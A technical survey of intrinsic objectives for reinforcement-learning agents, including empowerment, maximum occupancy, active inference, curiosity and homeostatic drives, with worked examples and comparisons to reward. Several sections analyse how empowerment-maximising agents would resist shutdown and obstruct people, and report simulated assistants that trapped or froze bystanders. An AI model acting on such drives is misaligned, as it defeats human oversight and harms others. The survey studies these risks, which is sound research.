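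Designers can also forbid dangerous behaviour directly. The agent described in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) must not stop people from pressing its off switch, and must ensure that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent breaks these rules, if it has learned its safety objectives accurately and plans almost optimally. Until someone shuts it down, the agent maximises an ordinary utility function, so people still have to notice a badly chosen goal in time to press the switch.

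## Objectives that come from within the agent

In all the methods described so far, somebody outside the agent supplies the goal as a reward, a formula, a limit or a target. Researchers have also proposed objectives that an agent can compute from its own model of the world and its condition. One of the best known is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. Ringstrom proposes that agents use empowerment to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

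### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated an agent's actions as a message and the resulting state as the signal that arrives. In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits, that a sender can get through it. The empowerment of a state s over n steps is the capacity of the channel from actions to states:

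Empₙ(s) = max I(A; Sₙ | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and Sₙ is the state n steps later. The mutual information I is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose a sequence.

If nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In a corridor, the parcel robot can step forward, step back or wait, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a dead end it can only step back or wait, which gives 1 bit. If the robot can reach four rooms, a key that opens four more raises its empowerment from 2 bits to 3.

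Randomness lowers empowerment. If the robot can choose between two doors but goes through the wrong one 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the floor is so slippery that the robot slides to a random spot whatever it does, its empowerment is zero, however many spots there are.

The usual way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between working out how well one could guess the action from the resulting state and shifting probability towards the actions that are easiest to guess. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019), Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya mapped empowerment in a gridworld and found it lowest near corners and dead ends. They also added empowerment to an ordinary reward. Simulated robots then did better early in training and finished about level with other leading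 methods.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten.

### What a key is worth

Ringstrom and Schrater reduce this computation by calculating empowerment over options instead of single steps. Three options might take the robot across the house, while three steps would move it only three cells. The option kernels already predict where and when each option ends, so the agent can measure how much its choice of options affects its distant future.

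The agent can then rank the plans it has found by their empowerment gain, which is its expected empowerment at the end of the plan minus its empowerment now. It can value an object in the same way, by comparing two states that differ only in whether it has the object:

value of the key = Empₙ(s with the key) − Empₙ(s without the key)

Ringstrom and Schrater illustrate this in a gridworld with a key and a locked door, using a horizon of three. The key had value only near the door when they computed empowerment over single steps, but it had value everywhere when they used options. Without the key, the agent could complete only one task, so its option empowerment was log₂ 1 = 0.

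This small demonstration maps a single gridworld, with the agent's internal levels held fixed. Each map is scaled to a maximum of 1, so it shows where the key is valuable but not how valuable it is in bits. The maps also don't show that an agent guided by these values would choose sensible goals.

One reason for doubt is that empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can bring about, whether or not anybody wants them. A panel of eight light switches gives the robot 256 combinations, or 8 bits, if it has time to set all eight. The key to four more rooms adds only 1 bit. The designer could leave the lights out of the robot's description of the world, but would then be deciding which outcomes matter, and empowerment was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

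### The dispute over pole balancing

Ringstrom defended empowerment against Sommer in the final debate of January 2026. According to Sensorimotor AI, Sommer accepted that empowerment is sometimes useful but called it "too compulsive" for a general principle. His example was balancing a pole. Somebody who does this well keeps the pole still, so their actions and what they sense share little information, and maximising that shared information doesn't describe what they are doing.

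Several papers have tested this example. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone gave a simulated agent a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it directly. With no reward except empowerment, the agent swung the pole back and forth to build up energy, then balanced it upright. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) got the same result with an agent that could vary its force continuously instead of choosing from a few fixed levels. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) extended the result to a double pole and to a pole on a moving cart. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), an agent rewarded only for empowerment balanced the pole on a cart about as well as agents rewarded directly for keeping it upright.

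The upright position has high empowerment because a small push there can send the pole either way, whereas a hanging pole swings back. This is compatible with Sommer's observation because empowerment is the most information that could pass from actions to states if the agent chose its actions for that purpose. If a controller corrects every lean and the pole always ends up vertical, the last push can't be inferred from the pole's position, so almost no information passes from actions to states. An agent can therefore seek a high-empowerment state and send very little information once it is there.

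The pole-balancing example doesn't count against empowerment, but it doesn't establish a general principle either. Jung and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent has to stay within a stable region, and said they expected empowerment to suit such tasks particularly well. An agent maximising empowerment would balance the pole upright even if the agent's owner wanted the pole to hang still.

Ringstrom's larger claim was that empowerment is necessary. He said he knew of no other information-theoretic measure that explains how things become valuable in a particular context, and that without such a measure an agent has competing values and no principled way to weigh them. Sommer conceded that empowerment can matter in some contexts but did not concede that it is universal.

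### The maximum occupancy principle

Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose that an agent should keep its future as varied as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second how varied their results are. The weights α and β set the balance between them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that no other measure of variety satisfies a short list of conditions, such as adding up over the parts of a path.

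With α = 1, β = 0 and no randomness in the environment, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(γV(s′)), where s′ is the state the action leads to. Suppose the parcel robot has five actions. When its battery is full, all five lead to equally good states, so it takes each 20% of the time. When the battery is nearly flat, one action reaches the charger, where the value is 10, and the other four leave the robot stranded. A stranded robot can only stay where it is, so the value of that state is 0. At γ = 0.9 the weights are e⁹, or about 8,103, for the charger and 1 for each of the others, so the robot goes to the charger 99.95% of the time, even though its objective includes no reward for charging.

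Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this on a simulated mouse that has to fetch food while a cat chases it. They compared it with a mouse that got a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive and took enough random actions to give both the same average lifespan. Both mice learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then grab the food. The rewarded mouse went clockwise 90% of the time, while the first mouse went each way about equally often.

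An agent that seeks variety doesn't always do what its owner wants. Given a pole to balance on a cart, the occupancy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, whereas an agent rewarded for survival held it nearly upright. If β is positive, the agent also values randomness that it doesn't control, so it is drawn to the slippery floor even though the floor gives no empowerment. In one experiment, agents with a larger β spent more time in a room where every move had a random result, although agents that looked far enough ahead avoided the room more because they couldn't reliably find food from there.

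### Active inference

Active inference is a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The agent holds beliefs about what it can't see and has a distribution P* of states it prefers to be in. It picks actions with a low expected free energy:

G(a) = E[ln P(s′ | a) − ln P*(s′)] + E[−ln q(o′ | s′, h′)] + γ × (expected G of what follows)

The first term, called risk, is large when the states the agent expects differ from those it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is large when its observation o′ will give little information about the hidden facts h′.

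Suppose the parcel robot gives a preferred probability of 0.9 to having a charged battery and 0.1 to having a flat one. If it stays on its charger, the risk is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Its sensor gives random readings of the neighbour's gate from there, so the ambiguity is ln 2 = 0.69. If it drives to the gate, it will see clearly whether the gate is open, so there is no ambiguity, but its battery will go flat half the time, for a risk of 0.51. Looking one step ahead, the robot adds risk and ambiguity for each option and chooses the lower total, so it drives to the gate (0.51) instead of staying (0.80). If the preferred probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the totals would be 0.70 for staying and 1.61 for driving, and it would stay. The robot's behaviour therefore depends heavily on preferences that somebody has to choose.

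*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared active inference, maximum occupancy and empowerment on a 5×5 grid with food in two opposite corners. Food came and went, and the agent could see whether a corner had any only by standing in it. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent with no energy died. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid dying.

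The designer chooses a setting that controls how randomly the active inference agent acts. When this setting made it about as random and as long-lived as the occupancy agent, it travelled between the two corners 3.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. Making it less random lengthened its life but kept it near one corner. Over the range tested, the entropy of its position fell from 2.7 to 0.7, which is like going from 15 equally visited cells to two. The empowerment agent also stayed near one corner. It looked only five steps ahead, and the other corner was eight steps away. Options are meant to remove this limitation.

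Moreno-Bote helped to develop the maximum occupancy principle, and counting trips between corners favours it. Someone who cared only about the agent's survival would choose active inference with little randomness. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, considers the two theories closely related. Both kinds of agent seek variety subject to the constraint of staying alive. Active inference states that constraint as a preference, while under the maximum occupancy principle it follows from the fact that a dead agent has no options.

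### Curiosity

Sommer defines curiosity as designing the best experiment. The agent has some hypotheses and chooses the action that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about them the most:

information gain = H(hypotheses) − E[H(hypotheses | result of the action)]

The robot with two doorbells doesn't know which one brings the customer and which brings a dog, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose each ring has a 10% chance of being answered. An answer settles the question and no answer leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so the expected information gain is 0.1 bits per ring. Once the robot knows which doorbell is which, ringing again provides no more information about this.

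Curiosity and empowerment are connected here, because learning which bell is which gives the robot some control over who comes. Before it learns this, its choice of bell carries no information about who will come. Afterwards, the choice carries 0.1 bits per ring. But the robot could also be curious about tomorrow's weather, which it can't affect, and an empowerment agent would value learning about that only if the forecast helped it to act.

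Seeking information gain also differs from seeking surprise. A television showing static is unpredictable forever, so an agent that seeks surprise may never stop watching it. The static doesn't help the robot decide between its hypotheses about doorbells, so the information gain is zero. Information gain is difficult to use in practice because somebody has to supply the hypotheses or a way of generating them.

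### Homeostatic drives

Animals also act to keep internal quantities such as water and temperature near a set point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns this into a reward. If hᵢ is the current level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, the agent's drive is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

and its reward for a step is the reduction in drive, D before the step minus D after it.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the values that Dulberg and colleagues used in their four-resource grid, the reward for a drink depends on how much water the agent already has. Suppose the set point for water is 5 and the other resources are already at their set points. A drink that raises the water level from 3 to 4 reduces the drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. Going from 4 to 5 gives a reward of 1, and going from 5 to 6 gives a reward of −1. The agent therefore has a reason to stop drinking at the set point, unlike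 an agent that seeks as much control as possible, which has no such stopping point.

Before testing their modular agent, Dulberg and colleagues checked that a single network could learn from this reward. Its four levels started at 0.5 and each fell by 0.004 per step while it learned. Over the last 1,000 of 30,000 steps, the average level was close to whatever set point they had chosen, though usually slightly below it.

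Drive reduction makes the value of water depend on context without using empowerment, which weakens Ringstrom's claim that something like empowerment is necessary. It doesn't fully answer him, however, because the formula decides how much thirst counts against hunger, and the designer chose the formula. Each of the other objectives leaves the designer something to choose as well:

| Objective | What the designer still chooses |
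|---|---|
| Empowerment | which differences between states count, and how far ahead to look |
| Maximum occupancy | which states count as death, and the weights α and β |
| Active inference | the preferred states |
| Information gain | the hypotheses |
| Homeostatic drives | the set points, and how to combine the deviations |

### Control as an end in itself

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power by definition. If the parcel robot can reach eight rooms, it has 3 bits of empowerment. If its owner switches it off, it has one possible future and 0 bits. Preventing the shutdown therefore preserves 3 bits, whatever the owner wants the robot to do. People can also reduce its empowerment by getting in its way. If the robot can choose between two doors, it has 1 bit, and someone who sends it through the wrong door one time in ten reduces that by 0.47 bits. This gives the robot a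 reason to keep that person out of the corridor.

A reward maximiser may also seek power, but only as a means to reward. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, cite results by Alexander Turner and others suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, one door might lead to a single final state and another to a hall from which the agent can reach any of three others. If the designer assigns rewards to the four states at random, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. But some reward functions are exceptions, and a designer can look for them. A robot that gets its whole reward on delivery loses nothing if its owner switches it off afterwards. There is no such exception for an empowerment maximiser, because being switched off is always a loss for it.

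The occupancy principle also gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since an agent that is off can't vary its actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the result as a built-in survival instinct. A designer has more room to avoid this with active inference, where "off" could be one of the preferred states, or with homeostatic drives, which could leave it out.

A designer could also use empowerment only to choose among plans that already satisfy constraints, such as never blocking the off switch. Ringstrom and Schrater's planner allows for such constraints. The agent's safety would then depend on the constraints, which come from outside the agent, rather than on empowerment.

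### Empowering people instead

Some researchers want an AI system to maximise the empowerment of the people it works with. This is attractive because the system only has to leave them able to do more, and doesn't have to know what they want.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests how to continue a program. Predictable code carries little information about how the program will turn out, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Ellis and colleagues cut each finished program at a random point and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The method needs no ratings from users.

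They tested it on 18 people, who worked with this assistant and with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
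| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted fewer suggestions in total from the assistant they preferred, roughly 17 against 21. They seem to have liked being interrupted less often. That fits the aim of leaving decisions to the programmer, but any well-timed assistant might have had the same appeal. The training method also uses the unpredictability of the next piece of text as a proxy for empowerment. This is only an upper limit on the programmer's influence, and random typing would score highly on it. All the tasks were competition problems, so the results may not carry over to ordinary software.

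Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power in general, but say that their own work doesn't pose this risk because it concerns collaboration with people. The experiments by Yang and colleagues show a different danger, that an assistant can increase one person's control at another's expense. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment over three steps, and another tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers counted the layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random:

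| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the empowering assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. The empowering assistant still did much better than the goal-inferring assistant when both had the most power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze them, while the empowering assistant had already accounted for them when estimating the user's future.

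An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached noticeably fewer goals. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

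Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, think that channel capacity is the wrong measure of human power, because it isn't about achieving goals. Suppose Ana can choose between two certain outcomes, while Ben can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. Both have a channel capacity of 1 bit, since an observer could tell from the outcome which choice they made. But Ben can't count on getting anything in particular. Heitzig and Potham instead calculate a person's power as

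log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where C(g) is the probability that the person attains goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over everything they might want. Ignoring delay, Ana gets log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit and Ben gets log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. The probabilities come from a model of how people really behave, so controls that somebody doesn't know how to use add nothing to their power.

To combine people, they use a formula that gives little weight to those who already have a lot of power. In its simplest form, with Iₕ for the power of person h, it is

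P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−Iₕ).

If a user and a bystander have 3 bits each, P is 2. Suppose an assistant could raise the user to 10 bits by cutting the bystander to 1. The plain sum would rise from 6 to 11, so an assistant that maximised the sum would do it. But P would fall to about 1, and no gain for the user could make up for the bystander's loss.

Heitzig and Potham argue that a system with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They support this by analysing simple situations, and leave experiments to a companion paper. Their system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, but it doesn't need to know what any particular person wants. If the model overestimates what a person can do, the system may take away options that person needs.

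## Whether the alternatives are rewards in another form

An alternative to reward might just be a reward written differently. Deciding this requires a test for when two goals are the same. Abel and Ho, in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow one from linguistics, where two sentences can have different forms and the same meaning. A goal's form is the way it is written down, for example as a table of rewards, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. If a designer doubles every reward, the table changes but the ranking doesn't, so the goal is the same.

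Other changes of form do alter the meaning. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours might reward herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. As Abel and Ho point out, she could then collect this reward repeatedly by slowing down and speeding up again, unless she also penalises herself for slowing down. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out the general rule in 1999. A designer can choose any function Φ of the state and add

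γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run, the Φ terms of neighbouring steps cancel, leaving only −Φ(start). Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays as it was.

By this test, an alternative is a reward in another form if some reward function ranks all policies in the same order.

### Feasibility

Feasibility, the quantity that Ringstrom and Schrater maximise, passes the test. Under a fixed policy it obeys

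κ(x) = f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′).

The utilities in Bowling and colleagues' theorem have the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the discount can differ from one transition to the next. Using f₁ as the reward and f₂ as the discount, and averaging over what happens next, turns this formula into the equation for κ. Written out in full,

κ = E[ f₁(0) + f₂(0)f₁(1) + f₂(0)f₂(1)f₁(2) + … ],

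where the numbers in brackets are steps. Each term is the probability of getting that far without a success or a violation and then succeeding. For the robot that holds out a parcel at a door, f₁ is 0.76 and f₂ is 0.19, so the sum is 0.76 + 0.144 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.94, as before. The discount has nothing to do with impatience here. It is the probability that the robot is still trying.

Both papers take the varying discount from Martha White's 2017 work. Ringstrom and Schrater call it a continuation function, and they don't mention in the main text that it makes feasibility an expected reward. They write that, apart from one special case, their solutions don't correspond directly to those of the standard Bellman equation. This is true of the option kernel, but κ does correspond to the value function of a reward problem.

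An even simpler reward gives the same result. It is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, in a task that ends at the first success or violation. For the parcel robot, this sets c = 0 and γ = 1, which makes the short route worth 0.9 and the long one 1. Maximising feasibility therefore implies a breakage penalty of zero, so a broken vase counts the same as any other failed delivery.

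Whether feasibility counts as a Markov reward depends largely on whether the definition allows a discount of 1. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward picks the right policy for "eventually deliver" in every environment. Subramani and colleagues count only rewards with a fixed discount below 1 as Markov, so feasibility is not in general a Markov reward under their definition, though it is under Bowling and colleagues' broader one.

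The translation loses no information about the goal. Since f₁ = f_g f_c and f₂ = (1 − f_g) f_c, adding the reward to the discount recovers the constraint function, and dividing the reward by that sum recovers the goal function. At the door, 0.76 + 0.19 = 0.95 and 0.76/0.95 = 0.8, which are the designer's original numbers. The details of what happened are lost only when the agent sums everything into κ. This also happens in Ringstrom and Schrater's method, which is why they need the kernel.

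### The shortest-time rule

Their agent picks the fastest of the policies with the highest feasibility, and no single reward can express this rule. Suppose the robot can deliver at step 4, deliver at step 5 or never deliver, and prefers them in that order. Continuity requires some gamble between delivering at step 4 and never delivering to be exactly as good as a certain delivery at step 5, but no such gamble exists. If the gamble carries any risk of never delivering, its feasibility is below 1 and the robot prefers the certain delivery. If it carries no risk, the robot prefers the gamble because it is faster.

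Bowling and colleagues mention that in 1953 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and obtained utilities with several dimensions. Ringstrom and Schrater's full objective fits this description. Its first dimension is feasibility and its second is speed, which matters only when feasibility is equal.

A designer who knows the house can still get the right behaviour from one number by subtracting a small penalty for each step. For the parcel robot, the long route is better as long as 1 − 4ε > 0.9 − 2ε, so any penalty ε below 0.05 works. The limit shrinks as the long route gets longer, to about 0.000025 for a route of 4,000 steps, so no single penalty works in every house.

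Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge a special case, the shortest-path problem without randomness, where the total cost already gives the arrival time. A single cost is enough there because feasibility is always 0 or 1, so the agent never faces the trade-off that causes the general problem, a small loss of feasibility for a gain in speed.

### Sorting the other alternatives

| Alternative | What it takes to match its ranking with a reward |
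|---|---|
| Logical formula with a deadline | the automaton's stage and a clock in the state |
| Keeping each run's total near a target | the running total in the state |
| Homeostatic drives | the internal levels in the state |
| Information gain | the agent's beliefs in the state |
| Always being able to return | a different reward for each environment |
| Strict priorities and cost limits | impossible with one reward |
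| A target for an expected total, or an even spread of visits | impossible with one fixed reward, though a changing one can find the best policy |
| Maximum occupancy | a reward plus a bonus for random choices |
| Empowerment | the agent's model in the state, or a new reward whenever the model changes |

Homeostatic drives are easy to convert, since the agent already receives the reduction in its drive D as a reward. With discounting, these reductions add up to

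D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is the same for every policy, so "reduce your drive" and "keep your drive low" amount to the same goal, although the first rewards changes in drive and the second rewards low levels of it.

Survival takes more care. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the probability of staying alive for a given number of steps. Survival probabilities multiply and rewards add, so Yoshida uses the logarithm of each step's survival probability as the reward. In the test environment, a 3×3 grid with one food object and one harmful one, survival depends on the agent's battery level E. As long as the agent avoids the harmful object, the reward is

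−(E − 60)²/1000,

which is a homeostatic drive with a set point of 60. It is −0.1 at a level of 50 and −1.6 at a level of 20. The agent learned to survive with this reward.

Yoshida shows that the method maximises a lower bound on the survival probability rather than the probability itself, so it can choose a plan with a lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan always gives a 50% chance of survival, while another gives 90% or 15% with equal probability. The second is better on average, at 52.5%, but the expected logarithm of its survival probability is −1.00, against −0.69 for the first, so the agent picks the first. The designer can make the reward exact by using the survival probability as the discount and giving a reward of 1 at the end of the period, as in the equation for κ.

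### Limits and random choices

Enlarging the state cannot make a limit on expected cost equivalent to a reward, because such a limit violates independence. Suppose the parcel robot's breakages may not exceed 5%. This limit allows the robot to take the short route on half of its runs but not on all of them, so the owner prefers the first policy. Now suppose that, under either policy, the robot tosses a coin before each run and takes the long route if it lands heads. The first policy then uses the short route on a quarter of runs and the second on half. Both are allowed, and the owner now prefers the second because it is faster. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a limit violates continuity.

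*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a constrained problem is equivalent to an unconstrained one with a modified reward if the objective includes a strictly convex penalty, such as one for predictable behaviour. At the critical value of 0.729, the parcel robot's routes tie. If the robot also gets a small bonus for choosing its route unpredictably, the only best policy is to take each route half the time, as the owner wanted.

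But this reward still doesn't rank the other policies as the owner would. With the penalty at that level, only the bonus distinguishes them, so a robot that takes the short route on 60% of runs scores higher than one that takes it on 30%, even though only the second respects the limit. This matters if training stops short of the best policy.

The maximum occupancy principle includes a bonus for varied actions. This bonus isn't a Markov reward, because it depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on the action the agent takes. Subramani and colleagues prove that objectives with such bonuses can express rankings that reward machines and temporal logic can't. They also warn that many methods for learning a goal from people assume a Markov reward. For example, a model trained on human judgements of backflips might output a number for each transition. A model of that form can't represent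 a cost limit, however many judgements it learns from.

### Goals about how an agent spends its time

Suppose a robot guards either the kitchen or the study each night, and its owner wants it to divide its nights evenly. An ordinary reward function gives the same reward for every night in the kitchen, but the more nights the robot has already spent there, the less another one serves the owner's goal.

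Researchers describe such goals with the occupancy d(s, a), the share of its time that an agent spends in state s taking action a. The expected reward is Σ r(s, a)d(s, a), a weighted sum of these shares. In a convex MDP, the agent instead minimises a convex function f(d), one that curves upwards. To spread visits evenly, f can be Σ d ln d, the negative entropy of d. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same best policies. Under any fixed reward, there is some room that the agent could always guard and do at least as well as by mixing, but always guarding one room is the worst way to spread visits.

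A changing reward can still find the answer. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) describes an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to the rate at which the objective would rise with more visits there.
3. Find a good policy for that reward and add it to the mixture with a small weight.

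For entropy, the reward is −ln d(s), apart from a constant. If the robot has spent 80% of its nights in the kitchen, another night there gives a reward of 0.22, and a night in the study gives 1.61. The best response is therefore "always guard the study". If this policy is added to the mixture with a weight of 10%, the kitchen's share falls to 72%, and after five rounds it is 47%. The reward is then higher for the kitchen, and the share stays close to half from then on, or closer still if the weights are smaller.

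Zahavy and colleagues extend the idea to any convex f by treating the problem as a game. One player is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other keeps changing the reward. The guaranteed error of the average policy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Cost limits are a special case, in which the second player adjusts the penalty weight λ. Imitating an expert is another, with f measuring how far the agent's occupancy is from the expert's. A target for expected deliveries also fits, because the squared distance from a target is convex. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) uses the changing reward to train a set of policies that differ from one another.

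The paper's title is compatible with its proof because reward is enough as a training signal, even though no fixed reward expresses the goal, which f defines throughout. The result also applies only to averages, so the finished robot may pick "always kitchen" or "always study" at random and keep to it for a year. An owner who wants every week to be balanced needs a robot that remembers where it has been.

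### Empowerment as a reward

If an agent's model of the world never changes, its empowerment is an ordinary reward. The empowerment of a state depends on the transition probabilities and the horizon, not on the policy the agent follows, so a designer could calculate it for every state in advance. Ringstrom and Schrater rank plans by empowerment gain, which is the sum of the changes in empowerment at each step. Bowling and colleagues turn any utility over histories into rewards in the same way, by making each step's reward the change in utility.

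However, the model changes as the robot learns. The key to four more rooms is worth 1 bit only once the robot has learned what the key does, so two robots in the same place with different experience would need different rewards. Adding the whole model to the state solves this in principle, but the number of possible models is enormous.

Ringstrom and Schrater say empowerment isn't a reward because the agent derives it from its own model rather than receiving it from outside. This is a disagreement about what "received" means. Bowling and colleagues explicitly include rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations, so a defender of the reward hypothesis needn't exclude empowerment.

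A related quantity shows how such a reward works during training. In a method called DIAYN, an agent receives a random label z and learns a different skill for each label. Its reward in state s is

log p(z | s) − log p(z),

which is high when an observer could guess the label from the state. With four equally likely labels, the agent gets 2 bits in a state that gives the label away and nothing in a state that reveals no information about it. The average reward is the mutual information between skills and states. Zahavy and colleagues note that maximising it is not a convex problem, so their guarantee doesn't apply. The reward also changes whenever the skills do, since p(z | s) depends on where each skill leads.

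### What a change of form can still achieve

A designer can also turn rewards into feasibility. The parcel robot with c = 3 and γ = 0.9 has rewards of 1 for delivery, −3 for breakage and 0 for anything else. Adding 3 to each and dividing by 40 gives 0.1, 0 and 0.075, which are small enough to serve as success probabilities f₁ alongside a probability f₂ of 0.9 of carrying on. If the robot keeps collecting 0.075 per step after a delivery or a breakage, the long route has a feasibility of 0.766 and the short one 0.762, so the long route still ranks higher. The same conversion works for any bounded reward with a fixed discount below 1.

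The new form preserves the ranking, but it is a poor basis for planning and useless for explaining the plan. On an ordinary step in an empty corridor, the robot "succeeds" with probability 0.075 and "violates a constraint" with probability 0.025, and neither event corresponds to anything in the house. An option kernel built from these functions would therefore describe fictitious events.

Abel and Ho make the same point with everyday goals. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same, but the second is easier to plan for because one can start with a single dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. In their table of goal languages, Markov reward, distributional reinforcement learning and first-order logic have equal expressive power, but distributional methods can help an agent generalise, and logic lets people build goals out of propositions. They list satisficing as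 more expressive than Markov reward, with unknown computational advantages.

Ringstrom and Schrater can therefore fairly claim that their form is more convenient for some purposes. An owner who wants the robot to avoid a flat battery as well as a broken vase multiplies the constraint function by another factor. With penalties, the owner would have to decide how bad a flat battery is compared with a broken vase. The constraint function avoids that decision by treating all violations as equally bad, so its advantage disappears if the owner cares which one happens.

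Defenders of reward can claim that feasibility fits their hypothesis and that only the shortest-time rule falls outside it. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly. Even if that is true, it wouldn't follow that the system contains a reward function or was trained on one.

Ringstrom and Schrater assume that the agent knows its environment, but the reduction lets ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms estimate κ from experience, with a reward of 1 for each success and the run ending at a violation. The agent would still have to learn the kernel separately, because many different combinations of end states and times can give the same κ.

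## Learning without reward and receiving the task later

Ringstrom and Schrater's agent starts with a correct model of a small gridworld. A robot in a real building has to learn from experience, and its owner may not yet know which tasks it will do. Several research groups have built agents that learn about an environment before receiving a task. Some of these agents control simulated or real humanoid robots, but many still receive the task as a reward.

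### Exploring first

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much experience such an agent needs. The agent first explores an unknown MDP in episodes of H steps, without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and, without exploring further, must use the data it has collected to compute a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The same data must suffice for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary picks them.

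Their algorithm explores without the owner's reward, but it still maximises rewards, which it invents. For each state and each step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and an existing reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to get there. A parcel robot with 100 positions and ten-step runs would need 1,000 invented rewards. The agent then follows the resulting policies in random order, estimates the transition probabilities from what happens, and plans with those estimates once it receives the owner's reward.

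The agent can ignore states it could hardly ever reach. With an allowed error of 0.1, this robot can ignore any position it has less than a five in a million chance of occupying at a given step, whatever it does. Over 100 positions and ten steps, with at most 10 units of reward to lose each time, the robot loses at most 0.05 units by ignoring these positions.

With S states and A actions, the algorithm needs roughly H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. In the worst case, any algorithm that explores without a reward needs at least about H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its reward from the start needs about H²SA/ε², smaller by a factor of S. Roughly speaking, an agent with a known reward only has to learn how good each action is, while an agent without one has to learn where each action leads, which may be any of the S states.

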